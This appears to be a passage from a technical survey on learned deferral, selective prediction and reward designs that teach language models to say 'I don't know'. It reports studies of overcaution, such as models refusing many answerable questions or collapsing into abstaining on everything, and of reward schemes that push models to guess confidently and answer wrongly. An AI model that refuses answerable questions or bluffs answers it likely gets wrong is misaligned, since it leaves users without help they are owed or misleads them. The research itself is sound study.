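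average error on answered cases + 32·max(0, target − coverage)².

The network is penalized for answering too few cases but not for answering too many, because dropping hard cases lowers the average error, which should bring coverage down to the target anyway. In practice this incentive can be too weak. Trained on CIFAR-10 with a target of 70%, the network answered 77% of the test images, and with a target of 75% it answered 80%. At targets of 90% and 95% it answered slightly too few. Memorization may also be part of the reason it answered too many at the lower targets, since a network that makes almost no errors on its training images gains little by abstaining from any of them.

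Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage after training. They run the network on held-out images, which need no labels, and set the threshold on the selection score so that the network accepts the desired share. This achieves the chosen coverage but doesn't establish whether 70% was the right choice. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant in which the network learns the target during training and a further penalty discourages low coverage. The weight on that penalty determines how strongly training discourages abstaining, and a designer can set it too high.

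### What the predictor gives up

Geifman and El-Yaniv compare their network, SelectiveNet, to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and so studies only the five easiest topics. When answering 70% of the images in CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet got 0.32% of its answers wrong, compared with 0.42% for an ordinary network that abstained when its confidence was low. SelectiveNet's internal representations separated the rejected images poorly by class, and they suggest that the network had used its capacity mainly for the images it would answer.

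Training a network for one coverage level becomes a weakness if someone moves the threshold later. When Geifman and El-Yaniv made the network trained for 70% coverage answer 90% of images, its error rate was 2.65%, against 2.43% for a network trained for 90%. The difference is larger among the fifth of all images added between 70% and 90% coverage, where the error rates imply that the first network got about 10.8% wrong and the second about 9.2%. The first network still beat the ordinary one, which had an error rate of 2.89% at 90% coverage.

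SelectiveNet has some protection against this problem. A third output, used only in training, has to predict the label of every image, including those the network will reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv found this output essential. Madras and colleagues suggest blocking the rejector's training signal from reaching the predictor, so that the predictor stays good on its own.

A predictor without such protection can give up much more. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, one of which the expert classified as well as anyone could, and restricted the model to a linear boundary. Setting α to 0, so that the model ignored the labels of all cases the expert got right, raised system accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over separate training. But if the expert leaves or reviews become expensive, the model has to classify a group it never learned to classify. An accurate confidence score wouldn't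 solve this, because it would be low for that group and the system would keep deferring.

The benefit of joint training may come mostly from this specialization. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet does better when it uses the predictor's ordinary confidence, rather than the trained selection score, to choose which cases to answer.

### Adding a rejector to a finished predictor

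The alternative is to train the predictor for accuracy alone, freeze it and then learn when to defer. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with one expert and no penalty for deferring, this second step is an ordinary classification problem. The deferral rule only has to learn whether the predictor or the expert is right in cases where exactly one of them is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) uses a validation set to train such rules for a small model that can pass cases to a larger one. The learned rules do better than a plain confidence threshold in some settings where the threshold fails, but they may differ little from it if the larger model's outputs are hard to predict.

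In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) learn a score that lets an operator change the deferral rate without retraining. They imagine reweighting the data toward cases where the model does well, and separately toward cases where the expert does well. The score is the model's weight divided by the expert's, and the system defers when the score is below a threshold. In the simplest version, each weight is e raised to minus the expected loss. For the model at 0.80 and the expert at 0.90, the score is e^(−0.20)/e^(−0.10), or 0.905, leaving aside a constant that is the same for every case. A deferral cost of 0.05 gives a threshold of e^(−0.05), or 0.951, so the system defers. A cost of 0.15 gives a threshold of 0.861, so it acts. These are the same decisions as before, but changing the cost now changes only the threshold.

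Freezing the predictor also prevents the deferral loss from inflating the predictor's confidence. A wrong deferral penalty still distorts the rejector, but it is much easier to correct there. However, a frozen predictor can't specialize, which seems to matter most when the model is small for its task. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 95.9% when they trained the classifier and the expert estimates together with shared internal features. With separate networks, accuracy was about 95.5%, and training them together or in turn made almost no difference.

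### Learned deferral and uncertainty estimates in eye screening

A designer can also skip the learned rejector and defer whenever the model's estimated uncertainty is high. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They tested two learned-deferral methods and five ways of estimating uncertainty, all built on the same type of network. For each learned-deferral method, they trained ten models with different penalties. For the uncertainty methods, they moved a threshold in 200 steps. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images the system did not defer. This should rise as the system defers more.

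As the deferral rate rose, both learned methods improved at first and then got worse, one beyond about 15% and the other beyond about 40%. Small changes in the penalty for deferring caused large changes in the deferral rate, so Wundram and Baumgartner struggled to produce models with high rates. A clinic with enough doctors to review 30% of its images might not find a setting that defers that share.

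In one of the learned methods, which had two stages, a small network used the outputs of several classifiers to decide whether to defer. The method learned a shortcut: it deferred mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When it deferred nothing, it was wrong on 56% of diseased eyes and 2% of healthy ones, so signs of disease were also signs of a likely error. Sending suspected glaucoma to a doctor is not a bad policy in itself, but it left the system with the diseased eyes it was worst at recognizing, and its balanced accuracy fell.

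Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more, while another, Monte Carlo dropout, got worse. The best was SWAG, which measures how much predictions vary across a range of plausible network weights. The uncertainty methods had sudden jumps too, and a slight change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer everything. Wundram and Baumgartner argue that these methods can't learn shortcuts for deferral, because their training doesn't depend on how anyone will later use the estimate.

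They then added noise or blur to the test images. Lowering the penalty for deferring now sometimes made one learned method defer less, and on noisy images the two-stage method consistently deferred images that it would have classified correctly. SWAG was the most robust to these changes. Doku found a similar weakness in classifiers that learn to spot exceptional cases. The chance that they ranked an exceptional case above an ordinary one fell from 71% on training data to about 62% after the data shifted. On photographs from a camera new to the models, none of Wundram and Baumgartner's systems classified well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

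The study covers one dataset and only two learned methods. Neither method's loss included a doctor's answers, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage of learning to defer, which is that it can account for where the expert is weak. The results are therefore better evidence against learning when to abstain than against learning whether to rely on the model or the expert.

### When the expert and the model know different things

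Some errors remain even with the right cost and perfect estimates. Pugnana and colleagues prove this with a task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four equally likely answers is correct. The model sees only one fact, such as a pattern in a patient's vital signs, and the expert sees only the other, such as something the patient said. Each can rule out two answers and must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. A system that combined the two facts would always be right, but a rejector can only choose between the model and the expert. If it sees only what the model sees, it can't be right more than half the time. Even a rejector that always picked a correct guess when there was one would be right only three quarters of the time.

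Changing the threshold can't help here, because the system can only decide alone or hand over the whole decision. Pugnana and colleagues propose *learning to ask*, in which the expert supplies information and a second model uses it in making the decision. The system asks when the expected reduction in loss exceeds a cut-off set by how many questions the expert has time to answer.

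## Rewarding language models for saying they do not know

Training a language model to say "I don't know" does not require estimating an expert's accuracy, but the designer still has to decide how to score an abstention. Designers usually score it the same as a wrong answer, and models trained this way stop abstaining almost entirely.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

When a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" never scores better than a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. It traces the first false statements to pretraining, since a model that can't tell some falsehoods from facts will produce both. It argues that guessing then persists because developers optimize models for tests that reward it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for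 expressing uncertainty, including the science test GPQA, the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes changing the scoring of such established tests instead of adding new hallucination tests. Adding one new test would still leave eight that reward guessing.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses the same scoring as its reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. One question gives the average of a run of consecutive whole numbers after one is erased and asks which number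 was erased, but doesn't say where the run starts. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Refusals fell for all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, found the same pattern with factual questions. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.1% of questions from the CRAG benchmark correctly and 44.5% wrongly, and abstained on the other 15.4%. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, it never abstained, and it got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong. Right answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7, which is an improvement under this reward. When the model could consult retrieved documents, the same training reduced errors from 43.5% to 39.5% because the model got much better at finding answers,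 but abstentions still fell to almost nothing.

### Adding questions that have no answer

Shi and colleagues tried a remedy that does not change how ordinary problems are scored. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some training problems so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a necessary fact, and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on these. In a sample they checked by hand, about 87% of the rewritten problems were unanswerable. When these made up 10% of the training problems, the three larger models refused between 79% and 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model refused only 4%, and learned to refuse reliably only when the share rose to 30%. Accuracy on problems with answers mostly fell by five percentage points or less, though three of the models lost seven to ten points on a small set of competition problems.

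This reward doesn't set a threshold on the model's confidence in its answer. Write a for the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p for the model's chance of solving it if it does have an answer. Refusing earns a on average and answering earns (1 − a)·p, so refusing pays when

a > (1 − a)·p.

If the model is sure that a problem has an answer, a guess with a 1% chance of success still has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". This training can teach a model to spot defective questions, but it never rewards the model for admitting that a sound question is too hard. Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned something broader, because refusals also rose on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B. They did not report how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers, so some of that rise could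 reflect a general reluctance to answer questions outside mathematics.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also reward the model for naming what is missing, which would let a user supply it. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, and the model earns another 0.7 if a second model judges that its explanation identifies the gap. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked examples, then applied this reward. Refusals on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which the model both refused and correctly explained why rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 refused 52.2% of them.

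The penalty of −1 keeps the model from abstaining too much. Without it, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. The penalty lowered the latter figure to 20.4%, which is still a lot of needless refusals. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten percentage points more than Abstain-R1, but refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. The penalty also makes abstaining on a hard but answerable question worse than getting it wrong, so it discourages admitting ignorance even more than right-or-wrong scoring does.

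Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often detect that a question lacks necessary information but keep reasoning anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that on unanswerable questions, such models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. They designed a reward that starts at 0.5, adds 0.5 for a correct response (which may be an abstention) and subtracts half the proportion of the reasoning that comes after the model first mentions missing information. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points.

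Shorter reasoning was probably not the main cause of the better abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained models on the same data, about 60% of it unanswerable, with a reward for correctness alone. These models also abstained better, though they lost two points on answerable questions, and their reasoning on unanswerable questions was only about 7% shorter than before. Models trained with a plain length penalty shortened their reasoning the most but lost nine points. The benefit clearly due to the new reward is that it saves computation without much loss of accuracy.

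### Three-valued rewards

To make a model abstain on sound questions that it would probably get wrong, the reward has to separate abstentions from errors. The scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer does this, and puts the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). Some researchers instead fix the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, so it pays when

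p > (1 + r)/2.

An r of −0.5 gives a threshold of 0.25, and an r of 0.5 gives 0.75.

Wei and colleagues gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be correct. On CRAG without documents, Llama trained this way answered 16.3% of questions wrongly, compared with 57.2% under a right-or-wrong reward, and its accuracy was only four points lower. On the hardest questions, which almost none of the tested methods could answer even with documents, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

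Wei and colleagues also varied r, again with documents. At −0.5 the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong, at 0 it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and at 0.5 it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. They conclude that 0 strikes the best balance. But their main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for abstaining, just as the reward does when r = 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points per 100 questions compared with 49.2 for the model trained with r = 0.

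Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version Reinforced Hesitation and vary λ itself. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. They then trained a larger model on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, where the tradeoff was less favorable. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on a third of the problems.

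In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The models reacted very differently to the same values of r. As r rose from −0.5 to 0.3, abstentions went from 0% to 41% for Qwen3 4B and from 0% to 100% for Granite 2B.

| Model and test | Reward in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
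|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG (Wei and colleagues) | None | – | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| | Right or wrong | 0 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| | +1, 0, −1 | 0.50 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH (Mohamadi and colleagues) | λ = 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| | λ = 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| | λ = 10 | 0.91 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA (Jha and colleagues) | None | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
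| | r = −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | r = 0 | 0.50 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| | r = 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA (Jha and colleagues) | None | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| | r = −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | r = 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | r = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Chow's rule could itself produce Granite's leap if the model's confidence barely varied from one question to the next. Granite is right on a little under half of the questions, so the rule would then have it answer nearly everything at a threshold of 0.25 and nearly nothing at 0.65. The questions have four options, so even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model never gains by abstaining at a threshold of 0.25. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. Chance may also explain why Qwen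 with r = 0 got ten points fewer right than the untrained model without making fewer errors.

Comparing models trained at neighboring thresholds gives a rough check on whether the penalty works as intended. If the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.91, the answers that disappear should be ones that were right between 50% and 91% of the time. On MATH, raising λ from 1 to 10 removed about 25 points of right answers and 3.5 points of wrong ones, so 88% of the lost answers were right, just inside the range. In Wei and colleagues' runs, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 removed answers that were right 63% of the time, which also fits. But raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 removed answers that were right only 13% of the time, so the model trained at 0.25 had been guessing even when its odds were too low for its reward to justify an answer. The check is rough because the models come from separate training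 runs and may also differ in ability.

### Collapse into constant abstention

A penalty for errors can also produce a model that abstains on everything, as happened when Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle model with λ = 20. This was a failure of training, because a better policy existed even under that penalty. The model trained with λ = 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with λ = 20, while a model that always abstains earns zero. The λ = 10 model had nearly collapsed in the same way, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training before recovering to 10%.

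In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw the same result with milder penalties. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the +1, 0, −1 reward on factual questions from Natural Questions, and found that abstentions rose sharply early in training while accuracy fell. In the worst case, with small training batches, the model soon abstained on every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, so the abstentions score higher. Once every sample is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning.

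Their remedy bases the reward for an abstention on whether the model can currently answer the question. If at least one sampled answer is right, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and an abstention earns −1, the same as an error. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

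On Natural Questions, Llama with KARL got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With the +1, 0, −1 reward it got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, and with a right-or-wrong reward it got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that combines the three rates but includes no penalty for errors. If each error carries a penalty λ, the ranking depends on the size of λ. For Llama, KARL does best of the three when λ is between about 0.5 and 1.5, and above that the +1, 0, −1 reward does better. For Qwen2.5 7B, KARL does best only when λ is between about 0.3 and 0.75.

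KARL does best at low penalties because its reward implies a low threshold. In a group of eight where the other seven samples all attempt an answer, abstaining earns more than answering only if p, the model's chance of being right, is below about 0.2. A model that is right one time in four will usually produce at least one right answer in eight, and the reward then counts its abstentions as mistakes. Counting them this way is reasonable for a quiz, but not where an error is nine times as bad as a review.

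*TIAR* also adjusts the credit for abstaining on each question. If a fraction p of the attempted answers in a group are right, the method adds 1 − 2p to the abstentions' advantage, which encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. This term changes sign at p = 0.5, so it strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving it. The method beat the plain +1, 0, −1 reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, by a measure that counts both missed and needless abstentions, and each result comes from a single training run.

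The opposite problem occurs when a model abstains so rarely that training has no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues' Granite model said "I don't know" on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training, and on none after reinforcement learning alone. Gao and colleagues got the same result when they used a right-or-wrong reward for the whole first stage, because the model had stopped abstaining by the time the second stage began. To avoid this, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, right answers fell from 66% to 35% and wrong answers only from 34% to 26%, which is worthwhile only if λ is about 4 or more.

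### Abstention in larger models

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether 11 leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, would abstain if the prompt stated a penalty for errors. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything with 90% accuracy loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

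An 8-billion-parameter model trained to abstain with *TIAR*'s method scored higher on abstention than three much larger proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on questions whose answers are unknown. However, it was less accurate on questions that depend on recent facts.

### Who chooses the penalty

In all of these experiments, the people who trained the model chose λ or r. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, and advise choosing among trained models by their error and abstention rates on a development set. That works for a model with a single use. A general-purpose model gets both medical and homework questions, and its developer may know little about how much an error would harm a particular user.

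The results on MATH give an idea of what happens when the same λ is used in every case. The table below shows scores for three of the trained models at different stakes, in points per question.

| Model | Errors cost λ = 1 | Errors cost λ = 8 | Errors cost λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with λ = 0 | 0.77 | −0.03 | −10.5 |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 | −5.4 |
| Trained with λ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −2.1 |
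| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model trained with λ = 1 is a good compromise for the first two columns. It scores highest at low stakes and only 0.03 points below the more cautious model when the error penalty is λ = 8, which matches the running example of an error as bad as nine reviews. At λ = 100, every model that answers does worse than one that never answers.

If a model can't tell high-stakes questions from low-stakes ones, the λ that earns the most reward is the average over all its questions. With one medical question for every nine about homework, the average is 10.9 and the threshold is 0.92. Homework users, whose threshold should be 0.50, get "I don't know" on many questions that the model would probably have answered correctly. Medical users get answers with up to an 8% chance of being wrong, when the limit should be 1%.

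Stating the stakes in the prompt only partly solved this problem when Mohamadi and colleagues tried it. They trained one model on MATH, drawing λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and including the value in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed λ of 3.6, the average of the five values. *TIAR*, by Wu and others (2026), lets the user state a risk score t between 0 and 1 and sets the reward for abstaining to 2t − 1. By the formula above, this makes the threshold exactly t. But a model may not learn to follow t closely, given how weakly Mohamadi and colleagues' model responded to λ. *Knowing When to Quit* avoids this difficulty by comparing a separate estimate of success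 with a cut-off that the operator can change after training.

Users can also lower the threshold unintentionally by asking again when the model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues put each puzzle to their λ = 1 model up to 64 times, until it gave an answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but errors rose from about 3% to 7%. About four in five of the extra answers were right. Answering at that accuracy is worthwhile at λ = 1, where the threshold is 0.50, but not at λ = 8, where it is 0.89.

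## Why training can miss the threshold that the reward specifies

Mohamadi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both saw models abstain on everything. In those runs, the reward specified a sensible threshold, but the models did not learn it. Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They also show that a standard step in GRPO can shift the threshold the other way, so that a model learns to answer questions where the reward favors abstaining.

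### How the reward and the KL penalty lose their force

Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate that depends on a single number, v. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

which is 0.88 at v = 2, 0.50 at v = 0 and 0.007 at v = −5. Write m for the average reward of an answer, p − λ(1 − p). The expected reward on the question is then σ(v)·m. Policy gradient moves v in proportion to the slope of this reward, which is

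σ′(v)·m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)·(1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is largest at v = 0 and shrinks toward zero as the model approaches never answering. A model that rarely answers gets little feedback on its answers, so it learns slowly. Researchers already knew about this slowdown. What Che and colleagues add is that the KL penalty, which should hold the model near its starting point v₀, weakens by the same factor. It pulls v back with a force of

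β·σ′(v)·(v₀ − v).

Suppose λ = 4.5, which makes an error 5.5 times as bad as a review and puts the threshold at 0.82. The model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each question in the easier half and a 0.2 chance on each question in the harder half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on the easier questions and −3.4 on the harder ones, or −1.475 overall. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model uses the same v for every question, starting at v = 2. The KL coefficient β is 0.001.

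| v | Probability of answering | Push toward abstaining | Pull back from KL penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.155 | 0 | −1.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.369 | 0.0005 | −0.74 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.155 | 0.0004 | −0.18 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.00005 | −0.010 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 | −0.0005 |

The pull from the KL penalty is less than 1% of the push in every row. The two would balance only at a v of about −1,470, where the model would in effect never answer. The total penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse, because a model that stops answering altogether incurs a KL penalty of about 0.002 and gains 1.30 in reward. Che and colleagues calculate that, in realistic cases, β would usually have to be well above the typical range of 0.001 to 0.05 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

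A penalty on the distance between v and its starting value would not include the factor σ′(v). With the same β, it would stop the fall in this example at an answer rate of about 0.5%. In Che and colleagues' simulations, such a penalty on the gate's settings let the model recover almost all the answers it should give, except when its internal signal of accuracy was weak. Developers normally use the KL penalty instead.

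The factor σ′(v) is just as small for a model that almost always answers. This may partly explain why Jha and colleagues' Granite model did not learn to abstain on mathematics problems through reinforcement learning alone.

### Three conditions for collapse

In the example, a model that answered only the easier questions would earn 0.225 per question, while one that abstains on everything earns zero. Che and colleagues identify three conditions necessary for the collapse.

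The first is that answering everything loses points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. With λ = 1, answering every question in the example would earn 0.1 points per question, and the collapse would not occur. The condition is probably common on hard questions. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, scores each response +1, 0 or −1, and when it launched in 2025 only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training the others on such questions with the same reward would initially push them toward abstaining. Their inference assumes that each model abstains when its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff.

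The second condition is that questions share what Che and colleagues call a bounded readout, meaning that the same weights produce v for every question. If each question had its own v, training would raise it for the easier questions and lower it for the harder ones, and with a weak KL penalty the model would end up following Chow's rule. Che and colleagues model the sharing by making v the sum of a shared offset and a gain multiplied by an internal signal between 0 and 1. Losses on hard questions lower the offset, which also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. Once the offset has reached −8, the model would need a gain above 8 to answer the easy questions again. Updates to the gain are also multiplied by σ′(v), so the gain grows only with the logarithm of training time.

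The third condition is that the model can choose to abstain during training. Che and colleagues remedy this by making the model always answer and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

In the class of models they analyze, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse, but having all three does not guarantee that it lasts long. In simulations with the same mix of accuracies, a model with λ at 3.5 or below was answering some questions within 10 units of training time, although answering everything still lost points. At λ = 4.5, this took about 33,000 units with one strength of internal signal and more than 10 million with two others. Raising the penalty slightly could therefore turn a brief dip in coverage into a collapse in which the model answers nothing for the whole of training.

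### Why the collapse looks like progress

The average reward in the table rises from −1.30 to almost zero as the model stops answering. Each answer still loses as much on average as before, but the model gives fewer of them. An engineer who plots only the average reward will see a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would in successful training.

Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. This happens because the push on v is nearly proportional to the answer rate once that rate is low. Halving the rate also halves the push, so the next halving takes about twice as long. The strength of the KL penalty has little effect on the timing.

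A curve that levels off at zero is a sign of trouble if a policy that answered the right questions would earn more. Plotting coverage as well would show the collapse directly. In the simulations at λ = 4.5, the model trained for 10,000 units of time answered no questions when it always took its more probable option. The best policy would have answered between 3.5% and 46.9% of questions, depending on how well the internal signal separated easy questions from hard ones.

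The model can eventually recover, because it slowly shifts its few remaining answers toward questions on which they earn points. Once those answers earn more points than they lose, the push on the shared offset reverses. Che and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as a long plateau rather than a permanent trap, but the training budget can easily run out before the plateau ends.

### How group normalization moves the threshold

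Group normalization, the step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, causes a different error. When a model rarely answers a question, a group of samples usually contains at most one answer, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. The calculation below uses λ = 4.5 and groups of eight samples.

| Group of eight | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the answer | Advantage of each abstention |
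|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, seven abstentions | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One wrong answer, seven abstentions | −0.563 | 1.49 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

The wrong answer has a reward of −4.5 and the right one a reward of +1, but their advantages are the same size. With a penalty of 100, the wrong answer's advantage would still be −2.65. When only one of the G samples in a group is an answer, its advantage is always √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

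Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on this question. The average reward for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage of answering is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = +1.06, so training makes answering more likely. The average advantage is zero only when the model is right half the time, which puts the threshold at 0.50 whatever the value of λ. With λ = 4.5, training causes under-escalation, the opposite of the collapse, because it encourages the model to answer questions on which its accuracy is between 0.50 and 0.82, when it should abstain.

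If the model begins to answer such a question often, more groups contain several answers, so the size of the penalty matters again and training lowers the answer rate. A model with a separate v for each question would settle where the two effects balance. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate at this point is roughly proportional to 1/G, so it depends on the group size and not on the penalty the designer chose.

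With small groups, the distortion can occur even when the model answers often. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, calculated the exact average update for a case equivalent to λ = 9, in which the model answers half the time and is right in 80% of its answers. The threshold is 0.90, so training should make the model abstain more. However, the normalized update favored answering with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and favored abstaining only with groups of 32 or more. Gao and colleagues used groups of eight in their main runs, as did *TIAR*, but both used λ = 1, which sets the intended threshold at 0.50.

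Gupta also considers the case where an agent's software saves a tool's result during training and reuses it for every attempt in a group. If success depends on that result, all the answers in the group are right or wrong together, and the threshold becomes 0.50 regardless of the group's size. Gupta did not train a language model, so the calculation doesn't show how often this happens.

Experiments with other rewards show that normalization can change what a trained model learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a bonus for diverse answers. With groups of four, the predicted share of one answer was 0.875 without normalization and 0.686 with it, and the model trained with normalization ended at 0.695. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that normalization made a forecasting agent's probabilities less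 accurate but hardly changed how often its top prediction was right.

*TIAR* found a related problem when it raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions. The higher reward changed the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which reduced the advantage of correct answers. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points, though this could be chance because there was only one training run. The method therefore adjusts the advantage of abstentions after normalization.

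Che and colleagues and Gupta both find that subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the update pointing the right way on each question. It doesn't prevent the collapse, which comes from the shared gate. Some training methods discard groups in which every reward is the same, but this doesn't prevent the collapse either. When the probability of answering is 0.001, about 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Discarding them makes each update larger, but the trainer has to sample many more responses per update. Che and colleagues prove that the average push from the reward per sampled response is unchanged.

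### The collapse in Qwen2.5 models

Che and colleagues tested the collapse by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. They subtracted a group average but did not normalize, so the second distortion could not have caused the result. On about 80% of the training questions, the model was right only 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. With the threshold at 0.82, answering everything lost points. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

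They then looked at 500 other questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs, each with a different random seed. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In each run, at least 432 of the 500 questions also passed a statistical test for accuracy above the threshold at every checkpoint.

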